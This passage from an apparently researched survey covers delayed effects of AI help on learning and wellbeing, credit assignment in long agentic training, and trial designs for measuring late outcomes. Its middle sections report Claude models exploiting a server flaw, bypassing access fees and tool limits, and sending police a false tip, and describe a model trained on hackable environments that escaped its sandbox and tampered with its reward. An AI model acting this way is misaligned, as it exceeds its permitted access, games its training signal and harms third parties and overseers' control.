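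For essays, by contrast, access to AI made little difference to the quality of the first essay, but students who had used it wrote clearer and more relevant essays without help a week later. A developer who judged the AI by the first essay would have underestimated its benefit, so short-term measures can hide delayed gains as well as delayed losses.

The opposite happened among students who mostly had AI write for them. Their first essays improved, but the improvement was gone a week later. Students who mostly asked for explanations kept their higher test scores. Like the programmers, these students chose how to use AI, so this comparison is less reliable than the main result.

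A trial in a Harvard physics course found similar agreement between what students liked and what helped them learn. According to KQED's *An AI tutor helped Harvard students learn more physics in less time*, fewer than 200 students took part in autumn 2023. They learned more than twice as much with an AI tutor as in their usual class, in less time, and felt more engaged and motivated. The results may differ from the Turkish trial's partly because the tutor replaced a class, whereas the Turkish chatbot replaced some of the pupils' own practice. The students and subjects also differed.

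*ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, a trial with 274 people, also found a benefit, with learning gains of 17% for people given maths help written by ChatGPT and 1.85% for people given no help. These trials show that AI help does not always harm learning, and that people do not always learn less from help they enjoy. The losses appeared when people could get the model to do the part of the work they needed to practise.

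### Weeks and years of use

Most of these studies measured the later effect within an hour or two. Effects on loneliness or long-term skill could take much longer to appear, and people might get better at noticing them.

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025) followed people for several weeks and randomly varied the chatbot's voice (engaging or neutral, for example) and the kind of conversation people had with it. Neither made a significant difference to loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot or problematic use. This suggests that some design choices that might affect how much people like a chatbot have little effect on their wellbeing within weeks.

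How long people used the chatbot was related to all four outcomes. People whose daily use was one standard deviation longer ended up slightly lonelier and more dependent, by 0.03 points on each scale, and socialised slightly less. The analysis adjusted for how lonely or dependent they had been at the start. But people chose how long to use the chatbot, and someone having a bad week might have used it more for that reason.

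If longer use did cause these changes, developers who selected models for the time people spend with them would be selecting for a small harm. The study randomly assigned people to kinds of chatbot and conversation, so it can't show whether longer use was the cause. That would take a trial that randomly varied the amount of use.

The evidence that spans years comes from observing people who chose for themselves whether to use AI. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a site for programming practice and contests, from 2018 to 2025. It looked for a pattern in their practice records that suggests reliance on AI. Users who showed more of this pattern improved more slowly, except those who had also qualified for elite contests. Among newer users who reached one of these contests, the International Collegiate Programming Contest, a shift towards the pattern was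 associated with better performance without AI.

The paper's explanation is that some people use AI in place of practice while others use it to practise better, and that contests that forbid AI admit mostly the second group. If so, the same practice record can be a bad sign for one programmer and a good sign for another. This explanation fits the smaller experiments, but the study didn't assign anyone to use AI and has no ratings of the help programmers received.

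There is no clear evidence yet that effects on learning grow or shrink with time. *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education* combined the results of many studies and found no significant difference between short and long interventions. This comparison could easily miss a moderate change, because longer studies also differ from shorter ones in other ways.

### Conversations that may weaken users' judgement

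The largest set of ratings comes from users of Anthropic's model Claude. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for conversations in which people might lose control of their own beliefs or decisions. A language model flagged conversations with any of three risks:

- The user might come to believe something false, for example because Claude confirmed a conspiracy theory.
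- The user might leave a moral judgement to Claude, such as whether their partner is a bad person.
- The user might hand over a personal decision or action, for example by sending a partner messages that Claude had written.

Severe cases were rare. In 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025, the most common, a severe risk of false beliefs, appeared in 0.076%. Moderate or severe risks appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle and less than 1% of those about software.

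The researchers examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk of any of the three kinds had a higher share of thumbs-ups than average.

The results were more mixed when the conversation showed signs that the harm had already happened. If a user seemed to have adopted a false belief, the share of thumbs-ups was still above average. But the share was well below average if the user had acted against their own values or accepted a moral judgement that wasn't really theirs. These users often expressed regret. For example, some had sent a message Claude had written and come back to say it hadn't sounded like them.

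Users therefore gave lower ratings when they had noticed a harm, as customers did in the shopping experiment once they knew what they had bought. This supports waiting for the outcome before asking for a rating, but waiting may not be enough when the harm is a false belief. Most users who had adopted false beliefs still held them, so they might give the same high rating if asked again later. Someone else would have to check whether the belief was true.

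These ratings come from real users, so they are more relevant to deployed models than most of the experiments, but they don't show that users preferred a harmful response to a better one. Each user saw only their own conversation and rated it as a whole. Flagged conversations often ran to dozens of exchanges, and people who disliked Claude's answers may have left before then. Users also chose whether to give a rating. Sharma and colleagues found the same pattern in every subject area, so the ratings aren't higher just because people are more generous when they talk about relationships. But differences in who stayed and who chose to rate could still explain the pattern.

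### From a preference to a trained model

The most useful evidence for training compares responses that a model could have given to the same person. Few of the studies do this, as the table shows.

| Evidence | What it compares | When the later effect was measured | Does the early judgement match it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice about conflicts | Supportive and critical advice | Same session | No |
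| Maths in Turkey | Two chatbots and no chatbot | Same session | No, by pupils' own estimates |
| New programming library | AI and no AI | Same session | Yes for reported learning, no for enjoyment |
| Undergraduates' essays and tests | AI and no AI | Straight afterwards and one week later | Mostly yes |
| Ratings of Claude | Flagged and average conversations | Same conversation | Only if the user noticed the harm |

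Only the experiments on advice compare two kinds of response and include people's ratings of each, but they measured intentions. The longest follow-up in the table found that enjoyment and learning mostly went together. There are too few studies, and they differ too much, to estimate what share of ordinary responses people misjudge. Researchers also tend to study subjects where they expect a problem, so counting studies would probably exaggerate how common the problem is.

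A trained model can also fail to learn a preference that users have. Sharma and colleagues tested this with a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless responses. They wrote 3,600 conversations with the help of a language model and kept the 360 most likely to draw out a response that weakened the user's judgement. They then had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 32 responses to each conversation, and used the reward model to pick the highest-scoring one from groups of increasing size.

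The share of the preference model's choices that weaken users' judgement hardly changed with the size of the group it chose from. A larger group gives the model more options, so a preference for or against such responses would have made their share rise or fall as the group grew. The model sometimes chose a response of this kind when a better one was available, but it had no strong tendency either way.

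This result is more reassuring than users' thumbs-ups, but it doesn't show that training solves the problem. A model that already gives such responses would keep giving them at about the same rate. The prompts were artificial, and the test covered one company's preference model, so other companies' models might behave differently.

OpenAI likewise reported that its main reward signal had restrained sycophancy until the GPT-4o update added users' ratings and made other changes. In both cases, the developers' reward seems to have been less short-sighted than users' approval. Neither company has said how much of the difference came from paid raters and how much from written rules or other sources, so the evidence doesn't show that paid raters look further ahead. It does suggest that training directly on thumbs-ups is riskier than using a reward model built for several goals.

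## Which step deserves the credit in a long agentic task?

An agent that uses tools may take dozens of actions before anyone can tell whether the task succeeded. *Credit assignment* is the problem of working out which of those actions caused the result.

*From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of 69 papers on this problem, puts agentic episodes at 10 to more than 100 turns. In one set-up for fixing software bugs, agents averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens. Small error rates compound over that many turns. An agent that gets each of 64 steps right 99% of the time, and can never repair a mistake, finishes 53% of its tasks. At 98%, it finishes 27%.

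Real agents do better than this because they notice and fix many of their mistakes. But they can't fix a mistake until it becomes visible, and by then it may be impossible to undo, as when an agent has sent an email or deleted a file that has no backup.

Suppose an agent is tidying a backup script and adds a line that makes the script ignore error messages. The output looks cleaner, and a rater might well prefer this edit to a messier one. Ten steps later the backup fails silently, and the agent deletes the original files because nothing indicates that the copies are missing.

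### The final score and what it leaves out

Developers now train agents largely on whether the whole task succeeded. Zhang describes the reward in this training as sparse and arriving only at the end. *TRACE* (Tao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which the agent searches, opens pages or runs code many times, and a program then checks its final answer. NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra, for example, learned from hidden tests at the end of long coding sessions.

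This kind of reward can reflect consequences up to the end of the task, so the criticism that training ignores later consequences is much weaker here, at least for task success. If the final test in the backup example checks for the original files, the whole episode gets a low score, including the edit that led to the loss. But if the test only checks that the script runs without error messages, the episode gets a full score.

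Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) gives real examples of side effects. Claude models used a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, and got round a token or fee that restricted access to data. They also used link-shortening services to get round the limits of their page-fetching tool. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal.

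In one case, Claude Haiku 4.5 was assigned to invent example tasks for randomly selected webpages and carry them out. It reached a page about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia and sent the police a tip about someone "matching the description", although the page contained no description. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the model's instructions prohibited logins, new accounts, personal data, purchases and destructive submissions, but "did not rule out form submissions". The police found the tip in their records, marked as spam, after Anthropic told them about it.

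A program that checked only whether the model had completed a task on the page would have counted the tip as a success. A person who saw that one step would probably have rejected it, because the harm was already visible. Catching it required someone to score that step, but not to follow the task any further.

The incidents don't show that preference training caused the behaviour. Most came to light in a transcript review that didn't compare training methods. *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* (Rijo, 2026) notes that Anthropic didn't say how many incidents it had found or what share of runs they made up. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the company describes most of them as "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction when it can't complete a task as given. Training that rewards only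 finished tasks could plausibly encourage this, but the report isn't evidence for that either.

An experiment Anthropic ran after more serious security incidents in the summer provides better evidence about flawed task rewards. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) describes deliberately training a model on 80 environments in which cheating could earn a high score. In simulations, the model broke out of its sandbox (the closed system meant to contain it), attacked outside systems and tampered with its own reward. The same model before this training, and several of Anthropic's public models, didn't misbehave to the same degree.

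Anthropic calls defective training environments "disproportionately large contributors" to misaligned behaviour, though not the only cause. During a month-long freeze that began in April 2026, it flagged more than 10% of the environments in its production mix for problems such as reward hacking, broken tasks and misconfiguration. An agent rewarded for the result of a whole task can therefore learn to do harm if the result is measured wrongly.

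### One score for the whole attempt

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used algorithm, has the model attempt the same task several times and compares the results:

A = (R − average R) / standard deviation of R

An attempt's advantage is its final reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the group's standard deviation. If two of eight attempts succeed, and success earns 1 and failure 0, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each success then gets an advantage of 1.73 and each failure gets −0.58. Training applies an attempt's advantage to every token the model wrote during that attempt.

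The method needs no ratings of individual steps and no separate value model, and it credits early actions for anything that affects the final score. But it can't separate good steps from bad ones within an attempt. In Zhang's example, one wrong tool call at turn 3 gets the same penalty as the dozens of correct actions after it. Tao and colleagues point out that a successful attempt may also include pointless searches, which training then reinforces.

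Hard tasks also waste a lot of computation. If all the attempts in a group get the same result, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from them. If the model completes a task 5% of the time, about 66% of groups of eight attempts contain no success.

*Learning CLI Agents with Structured Action Credit under Selective Observation* (2026), a paper on agents that type commands, describes several refinements, including GiGPO, which compares attempts that reach the same state. If three attempts reach the same webpage, for example, the algorithm can compare what each did next and how it turned out. This requires no extra episodes, but it helps only when attempts have states in common.

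### How many episodes it takes to judge one step

To find out whether a particular step helps, a developer could run many episodes with it and many without it. The number needed in each arm is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ is the success rate without the step and p₂ is the rate with it. The 1.96 corresponds to a significance level of 5%, which is the chance of a false alarm when the step makes no difference. The 0.84 corresponds to a power of 80%, which is the chance of detecting a difference of the stated size. The last column assumes 131,000 tokens per episode, as in the bug-fixing set-up.

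| Success rate without and with the step | Episodes per arm | Tokens for both arms |
|---|---|---|
| 50% and 51% | 39,200 | 10.3 billion |
| 50% and 55% | 1,560 | 410 million |
| 50% and 60% | 385 | 100 million |
| 50% and 70% | 90 | 24 million |

Halving the size of an effect roughly quadruples the number of episodes needed to detect it, because that number is inversely proportional to the square of the effect. A step that determines whether the task succeeds is easy to find, but most steps in a 64-turn episode probably matter only a little. Testing each of the 64 separately for a five-point effect would take about 200,000 episodes.

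Training doesn't have to establish the effect of each step with this much certainty. It makes many small, noisy adjustments, and the errors partly cancel out. Still, the calculation shows that one success or failure reveals little about any single step.

Rare harms are harder still. If an agent does something disastrous in one in 1,000 episodes, there is a 21% chance that 1,560 episodes will include no disasters. A group of eight attempts would include a disaster less than 1% of the time, so training would seldom have anything to penalise.

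Developers can save some computation by storing the state just before the step and running each alternative from there. Zhang proves that the average difference between such runs is an unbiased estimate of the step's effect if the runs start from the same state and share the same conditions afterwards. Files, servers and other hidden parts of the state have to match too, so pasting the old transcript into the model isn't enough. The method therefore requires an environment that developers can reset, such as a practice repository, which rules out someone else's website.

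Ordinary text logs may not reveal even whether a step helped or hurt. Suppose an agent restarts a server whenever a screenshot shows a warning, which happens in half its runs, and every run succeeds. The log doesn't include the screenshots. Perhaps the restart rescued the runs with a warning and would have been harmless in the others. Always restarting would then succeed 100% of the time, and never restarting would succeed 50% of the time. But perhaps the warning was trivial, and a restart would have ruined the other runs. In that case, always restarting would succeed 50% of the time, and never restarting would succeed 100% of the time. Both explanations fit the log exactly, so no amount of such data can settle whether restarting helps. Zhang proves this limitation using an abstract version of the example.

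### A learned value for each turn

A value model predicts, from the state after each turn, how likely the task is to succeed. If intermediate steps earn no reward, the credit for a step is the change in that prediction:

credit = V(state after the step) − V(state before the step)

This reduces the number of episodes needed because it leaves out much of the luck in later steps. Suppose the next state has a 40% chance of success in half the episodes and 60% in the other half without a certain step, and 45% and 65% with it. The average difference is five points, as in the second row of the table. Each prediction is only 10 points from its arm's average, so the predictions have a variance of 0.01. Final results, which are always 0 or 1, have a variance of about 0.25. Comparing predictions therefore takes 63 episodes per arm instead of 1,560.

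That figure assumes perfect predictions, and the value model needs its own training data. But the model can combine what it learns from similar states across many tasks, so developers don't have to start from scratch for every step.

ArCHer learns the value of whole messages at one level and uses it to train the choice of tokens at another. Zhang credits it with pioneering hierarchical multi-turn training for language-model agents in early 2024. *SWEET-RL* (2025) gives its value model information that the agent can't see, such as the reference solution to a programming task. Knowing what the finished program should look like makes it easier to tell whether a question to the user is useful. On ColBench, a set of programming and web-design tasks done with a simulated user, the method's success and win rates were six percentage points higher than those of other leading algorithms.

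Tao and colleagues avoid training a value model. Their method, TRACE, takes a frozen copy of the original language model and measures how probable the known correct answer is, given everything the agent has found so far. The *gap* d is the average negative log-probability of the answer's tokens, plus a small constant, so it shrinks as the answer becomes easier to predict. The credit for a step is

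log(d before the step / d after the step)

A step that halves the gap always earns a credit of log 2, or 0.69. Narrowing the gap from 0.2 to 0.1 therefore earns far more than narrowing it from 5.1 to 5.0, which earns 0.02. The credits for all the steps add up to the logarithm of the ratio of the first gap to the last, so an agent can't increase the total by adding useless searches.

Like single-turn scoring, this one-step credit misses an action's later consequences. A search may return only a list of links, and the answer becomes predictable only when the agent opens one. Tao and colleagues therefore average the credit over the next few steps. The table uses invented gaps and a window of two steps. It leaves out the discount for later steps and a term that adds the final result to the last few turns.

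| Step | Gap before and after | One-step credit | Credit with a two-step window |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search returns a list of links | 4 and 4 | 0 | 0.69 |
| Agent opens the right page | 4 and 1 | 1.39 | 0.69 |
| Agent repeats the search | 1 and 1 | 0 | 0 |

On BrowseComp-Plus, a benchmark of difficult research questions with a fixed collection of documents, training with TRACE raised a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model's score from 7.2 to 35.6 and a 30-billion-parameter model's from 8.4 to 42.6. Turn-level credit accounts for only part of these gains, because TRACE also uses the ordinary reward for a correct final answer.

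The method needs a known answer and measures only progress towards that answer. An agent that bypassed a paywall and found the answer behind it would receive positive credit for that step, just as it would for a legitimate search. Assigning credit more precisely doesn't help with side effects that the final score leaves out.

*VETTA* (2026) divides the credit further, among the words in each turn. In one example from ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks, an agent had to look at a book under a desk lamp. Its three actions received turn-level advantages of 1.49, 2.35 and 1.88. Within the last action, the words "desklamp" and "1" received an extra 0.42 and 0.44. These adjustments average zero across a turn's tokens, so they move credit between words without changing the turn's average. This one successful episode shows how the method works, but not whether the words that received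 more credit mattered more.

### How errors in the values bring back short-sightedness

Suppose a coding agent can either patch a failing function immediately or first read the code that depends on it. Patching immediately succeeds 50% of the time, and reading first succeeds 55% of the time. But the value model has learned that a passing test usually means success, so it predicts a 58% chance of success after the quick patch and 53% after the reading. Training therefore favours the patch. Collecting more episodes reduces random noise, but it won't correct the ranking if the value model keeps giving the visible test too much weight.

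If every prediction is within ε of the truth, the ranking of two actions is certain to be right only when their true values differ by more than 2ε. A five-point difference therefore requires errors below 2.5 points. A policy that follows the predictions can lose up to 2ε at every step compared with the policy it replaces. With one-point errors, the loss could reach 128 points over 64 steps, so the new policy isn't guaranteed to be any better. In practice, errors will partly cancel out, but long tasks still need more accurate values than short ones.

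How developers train the value model also matters. Jiang and colleagues fit theirs to the final results of complete conversations, which are noisy but include every delayed effect that the final score registers. Temporal-difference learning instead trains each prediction to match the reward that follows it plus the prediction for the next turn. This can reduce the noise, but an error in a late prediction then spreads to earlier ones, as it does between the regressions in Q-learning for medical treatments. Jiang and colleagues also consider this method resource-intensive and potentially unstable for language models, and think final results are good enough when the number of turns is reasonable. That probably excludes agentic tasks with 100 turns.

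Some methods deliberately consider only the next few turns. *Affective Flow Language Model for Emotional Support Conversation* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) estimates how useful a supportive strategy is by simulating at most three further turns. A language model rates the replies for empathy, information, naturalness and strategy, and the average rating is the strategy's estimated value. A strategy that builds trust slowly over ten turns would therefore get credit only for what happened in the first few. The trained model chose the support strategy recorded in an existing set of dialogues 64.5% of the time, compared with 57.8% for GPT-4o, but this doesn't measure whether anyone felt better.

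### Ratings of individual steps

People or language models can also rate each step directly. Developers often use these ratings to train a *process reward model*, which then scores new steps. Rating each step is the method most likely to catch something like the false police tip, because the rater looks at the action itself and can reject it even if the task succeeds. MONA protects against multi-step reward hacking by having each step rated before its result is known.

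A rater would probably miss the edit to the backup script, though, because it looks harmless and its danger depends on a deletion that hasn't happened yet. Step ratings have the strengths and weaknesses of single-turn preferences, and here they also require technical knowledge. At one minute per step, a 64-turn episode takes more than an hour to rate.

Automatic ratings require fewer resources but can become less accurate. Tao and colleagues avoid a process reward model partly because its scores may stop tracking whether the final answer is correct. Zhang treats scores from such models and from language-model judges as stand-ins for a step's effect until researchers have checked them against real continuations. Of 42 papers that Zhang examined in full, 32 proposed methods that explicitly respond to the lack of a reliable way to check intermediate steps.

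### Comparing complete attempts

A person who compares two complete trajectories can consider everything in them, including side effects that no program checks. Algorithms can already learn from such comparisons of conversations, but for agents the reading time is a serious obstacle. A record of 131,000 tokens is roughly as long as a novel, so reading two at normal speed would take about 13 hours and produce a single preference. In practice, raters would rely on summaries, which could easily omit one line in a backup script.

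A verdict on a whole attempt also doesn't identify which steps deserve the credit. The losing attempt may contain mostly good steps, and direct preference optimisation makes all of them less probable relative to the winning ones. *Stability of Preference Alignment for Multi-Turn Control with LLM Policies* tested this method and others on a grid world and a racing task in which control is shared. Direct preference optimisation and a related method, contrastive preference optimisation, risked making the policy worse when the training data lacked rejected examples that were actually bad. Both methods also did poorly at recovering the full variety of good behaviours from a pretrained model.

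In the same study, adding a term that rewards imitation of demonstrated behaviour made GRPO more robust in some settings. Long agentic tasks may be especially prone to the problem with negatives, because a rejected trajectory is rarely bad throughout. However, both of the study's test tasks are much simpler than software work or web browsing, so the results are better evidence that training can fail than of how often it would.

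### Comparing parts from different stages

Raters could read much less if they compared short segments, but segments from different stages of a task are hard to compare. *STAIR* (Luan, Mu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a robot that has to go to an object, pick it up and bring it back. A rater comparing a segment of efficient movement with a segment of careful gripping has no good basis for choosing between them, and the choice provides little information about how to move or grip better.

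Raters may also just prefer later stages of a task. Luan and colleagues showed people segments of an expert policy opening a window with a simulated robot arm, and asked which segment was more beneficial for achieving the task. People tended to choose later segments. Because the policy was expert, every segment should have had almost no regret, so a rater who judged by regret would have had little reason to prefer one to another. People seem to have judged how near the arm was to finishing. That is closer to judging by bootstrapped return, which includes the value of the state a segment ends in.

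Suppose a task has ten stages with five possible actions in each. The agent chooses only among the five actions for its current stage, so the useful comparisons are the 10 pairs within each stage, or 100 in total. But the 50 actions form 1,225 pairs. If developers choose pairs at random, only 8% compare actions from the same stage. If raters always favour later stages, the other 92% give no information about which action to take.

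Luan and colleagues prove that when raters' preferences between stages are this strong, the number of extra comparisons grows, in the worst case, with the square of the number of stages. Their method learns how many steps usually separate two states and prioritizes pairs of segments that are close by this measure. It did better than existing methods on multi-stage robot tasks and was competitive on single-stage ones. They tested it only on simulated robots, but a coding agent also goes through stages, such as reading files, editing them and running tests.

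Single-turn preference training avoids this problem because it always compares two responses to the same prompt. Developers can do the same for agents by restoring one state and comparing two continuations from it, as REFUEL does for conversations.

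## How to measure delayed effects on real users

To measure delayed effects on real users, researchers have to assign responses to people at random and compare the groups. They can't test two responses on the same person from the same starting point, as a developer can with an agent by restoring the code repository between runs. Once a pupil has read the full solution, for example, researchers can't find out what that pupil would have learned from a hint.

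The four views about training predict different results from such a comparison. Suppose paid raters choose between two ways of opening a lesson, pupils rate the lesson when it ends, and a test weeks later measures what the pupils learned.

| View | Result that would support it |
|---|---|
| Raters already look ahead | The opening that raters prefer also leads to better test results |
| Compare whole conversations | Raters prefer the worse opening, but ratings of finished lessons match the test results |
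| Wait for the outcome | Ratings of finished lessons are wrong too, and match the test only once pupils know their results |
| Keep training short-sighted | Training on the test results raises test scores but worsens something that nobody trained on |

Delayed effects may well differ between kinds of request. Most trials on chatbot users have randomised each person only once, so they can't show how an early response changes the value of later ones.

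### Randomising the same person again

Murphy proposed the *sequential multiple assignment randomised trial* (SMART) for this problem in medicine. Researchers randomise each participant at every decision point, so each possible combination of early and late treatment has some participants. The treatment options can depend on how a participant has responded, but Murphy advises restricting them only for ethical, scientific or practical reasons.

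I-SPY2, a long-running trial of drugs that people with stage II or III breast cancer take before surgery, recently became a SMART. Norwood, Yau and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian adaptive randomization in the I-SPY2 sequential multiple assignment randomized trial*, describe its stages:

1. Each patient receives a randomly chosen experimental treatment for their type of tumour. It lasts about 12 weeks, with an MRI scan every three to six weeks.
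2. If the scans and a biopsy suggest that the cancer has probably gone, the patient can go straight to surgery. Otherwise, the trial randomises the patient again, this time among the best existing treatments.
3. Patients who still haven't responded well enough receive rescue chemotherapy, with no further randomisation.

The outcome is whether surgery finds any remaining cancer. For a given pair of treatments, the chance of success is

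θ₁γ₁ + (1 − θ₁)[θ₂γ₂ + (1 − θ₂)γ₃]

Here θ₁ and θ₂ are the shares of patients who go to surgery after the first and second treatments, and γ₁, γ₂ and γ₃ are the success rates among patients who have surgery after each of the three stages. A delayed effect appears when θ₂, γ₂ or γ₃ depends on the first treatment. Suppose 50% of patients on drug A and 40% on drug B go to surgery early, with an 80% success rate in both groups. If the later treatments succeed for 46% of A's remaining patients and 68% of B's, drug B has the higher overall success rate, 73% to 63%.

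The trial also gives new patients a better chance of receiving treatments that seem to be working. The probability of assigning treatment a is

ρ(a)^ψ / sum of ρ^ψ over all the treatments

where ρ(a) is the current probability that a belongs to the best complete regime, and ψ controls how strongly the trial reacts. With two treatments and a ρ of 90% for one of them, that treatment goes to 90% of new patients if ψ is 1, 75% if ψ is 0.5, and 50% if ψ is 0. Because ρ refers to the whole regime, the trial doesn't favour a drug just for its early results. In simulations, this rule led to more successful treatments than equal randomisation and identified the best regime at least about as often. In a trial of an assistant, it would reduce the number of users who get the worse version.

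### Trials for frequent small decisions

A SMART suits a few large decisions, but an assistant makes many small ones, such as whether to end an explanation with a question. Researchers can study these with a *micro-randomised trial*, which may randomise the same person dozens or hundreds of times. *Micro-randomized Trials with Categorical Treatments* (Lin and Qian, 2025) gives the example of HeartSteps, an app that promotes physical activity. At each decision point, the app suggests walking or stretching, or sends nothing. It also sends nothing when the person is unavailable, for example while driving.

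These trials estimate a *causal excursion effect*:

E[Y | action now, then no action for Δ − 1 decisions] − E[Y | no action now or for Δ − 1 decisions]

Y is an outcome measured over the next Δ decision points, and the average is taken over whatever happened to people earlier in the trial. Researchers usually set Δ to 1, which captures only the immediate effect. A longer window leaves much less usable data. If the app acts half the time and Δ is 5, only one occasion in 16 can be used in the estimate, because the app must happen to do nothing at the next four decision points. Micro-randomised trials therefore measure near outcomes much better than distant ones.

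*Micro-Randomized Trial of an AI-Simulated Practice Tool for Therapeutic Skills* (Louie, Converse and colleagues, 2026) reports a five-week trial in which 25 psychotherapy students practised speaking with simulated patients. After each session, the software randomly chose one of four review activities. These differed in whether they included AI feedback and whether students reflected on the whole session or on particular things they had said.

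Students gave the highest ratings to AI feedback combined with reflection on particular remarks. They rated its value for learning at 5.90 out of 7, compared with 4.61 for reflecting on the whole session without feedback. But this combination lowered a measure of how often students used strong questions in their next session, by 0.129 (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.25).

This is the kind of mismatch that single-turn ratings would miss, but the evidence for it is weak. The researchers compared three activities with the baseline on four skills, making 12 comparisons. If no activity had any effect and the comparisons were independent, at least one would still be significant 46% of the time. Students also rated only 91 of their 171 practice sessions. The drop may not be a loss, because the course was teaching techniques beyond the four basic skills the software measured. Louie and colleagues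 suggest that students were trying other approaches.

### A trial for a tutoring assistant

No one seems to have published a SMART of a general-purpose assistant. The closest trial is a pilot in Singapore of a lifestyle coaching app, described in *Feasibility of the "LvL UP" trial*. After four weeks, the researchers randomised app users again if they had completed fewer than six coaching sessions or rated the sessions' usefulness below four out of five.

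A similar trial could test an assistant for adults taking an online maths course. A single hint is unlikely to affect a test score weeks later, so each option below is a way of helping that the assistant uses throughout the stage.

| Stage | Information used | Options |
|---|---|---|
| Weeks 1–2 | Entry test | Open with a hint, or open with a full solution |
| Weeks 3–6, for learners below 60% on a quiz | Quiz taken without help, and the first option | Switch to the other opening, or keep it and add practice problems |
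| Weeks 3–6, for learners at 60% or above | Quiz taken without help, and the first option | Keep the opening, or help only after the learner has made an attempt |
| Each problem, throughout | Whether the learner has time | End with a question that checks understanding, or don't |

The near outcomes would be the learner's rating of each session and whether they solve the next problem alone. The distant outcome would be an unaided test in week 12, after which learners would rate the assistant again. Paid raters would compare hints and full solutions for the same problems. These measurements would test the first three views. Testing the fourth would require another trial comparing two models, one trained on raters' approval and the other on test results, on an outcome used to train neither. If about half the learners pass the final test, detecting a five-percentage-point difference in pass rates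 between the two openings would take roughly 1,560 learners for each.

Fresh and Shin (2026) explain in *What Is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?* that randomly instructing the assistant to give hints measures the effect of that policy, not of hinting itself. The hints may also be shorter or friendlier than the solutions, and either difference could affect learning. To isolate the effect of hinting, researchers would have to vary length and tone separately. They would also have to stop the assistant from learning from earlier participants' conversations, because otherwise later participants would get a different treatment under the same label.

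Participants in the Singapore pilot gave written consent, and the ethics boards of three universities approved the pilot. A trial of an assistant would need at least this much, because its purpose is to find out whether some versions leave people worse off weeks later. A clause in the terms of service wouldn't be enough. Learners should know that the assistant's help will vary and that some versions may turn out worse. They should be able to leave at any time and get a full solution whenever they ask for one. The analysis would still count learners who did either in their assigned groups, because the groups would no longer be random if they were removed.

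The assistant should also stop randomising when someone mentions illness, self-harm or an urgent deadline, as HeartSteps does when someone is driving. An independent committee could check the quiz results and end any option that scores too far below the others. Researchers shouldn't assign people to flattery or false claims to measure the harm, but they can compare the ordinary assistant with a version designed to flatter less.

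### What ordinary logs hide

Developers already have records of millions of conversations, but these can give misleading estimates of delayed effects. The opening response affects which users reach turn ten, so comparing only those users risks Berkson's fallacy.

Suppose half of all users bring easy problems and half bring hard ones. If the model opens with a full solution, 10% of the easy conversations and 50% of the hard ones last until turn ten. If it opens with a hint, 50% of both kinds last that long. From turn ten onwards, users solve 80% of the remaining easy problems and 40% of the remaining hard ones, whichever opening they got. For every 1,000 users, the log looks like this.

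| Opening | Easy problems at turn ten | Hard problems at turn ten | Share solved afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full solution | 50 | 250 | 47% |
| Hint | 250 | 250 | 60% |

The hint made no difference to anyone's chances from turn ten onward. Users who got it seem to have a 13-point advantage from that point because most people with easy problems who got the full solution had already left satisfied.

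Randomising the opening doesn't prevent this mistake if researchers then sort conversations by what happened in them. Fresh and Shin imagine a therapist and an internet troll who both talk to a deliberately rude chatbot. The therapist calms the conversation, while the troll makes it worse. If a researcher compares polite conversations with rude ones, the difference partly reflects what each user was like beforehand.

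Adjusting for the state of the conversation midway, to compare users who were in the same position, can bias the comparison. A causal diagram shows why. Each arrow means "affects", and the log doesn't record motivation.

- First response → understanding midway → test result
- Understanding midway → second response → test result
- Motivation → understanding midway
- Motivation → test result

Suppose 60% of learners understand the topic midway after a hint and 40% do after a full solution. With either response, 80% of those who understand midway pass the test, compared with 30% of the others. Overall, 60% pass after a hint and 50% after a full solution, so the hint raises the pass rate by ten percentage points. Adjusting for midway understanding hides this entire effect, because the hint works by improving that understanding.

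The adjustment can also create a false effect, again through Berkson's fallacy. Learners who understood the topic despite an unhelpful opening are more likely to be highly motivated, so the opening appears to produce results that come from their motivation. Mahar, McGuinness and colleagues (2021) warn in *A scoping review of studies using observational data* that a single regression on all the treatments and intermediate measurements can produce both errors.

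Researchers can't ignore the midway state, though, because it influences the assistant's choice of second response. Stage-by-stage methods such as Q-learning adjust for it when estimating the effect of the second response, but not when estimating the effect of the first. For these methods to work on logs, the logs must include everything that influenced both the choice of response and the outcome, and every option must have had some chance of being used. These conditions are hard to meet in medicine. Of the 63 studies that Mahar and colleagues reviewed, only 18 mainly addressed a clinical question, while the rest mainly developed methods.

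Developers have an advantage over doctors here because they can record all the text a model uses to choose its response. A user's hidden traits can affect that choice only through this text. But almost every conversation is unique, so researchers have to group similar histories, for example by how confused the learner seems. Broader groups mix situations in which the same words have different effects.

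A simpler solution is to generate two responses at a chosen turn and send one at random. Fresh and Shin recommend randomising individual turns in this way, although the result applies only to the kinds of moments the researchers chose. Logs are still useful for measuring how common a pattern is. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) reports an analysis of over 3 million conversations for this purpose, alongside a 28-day randomised trial of 981 people.

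### Choosing the outcome

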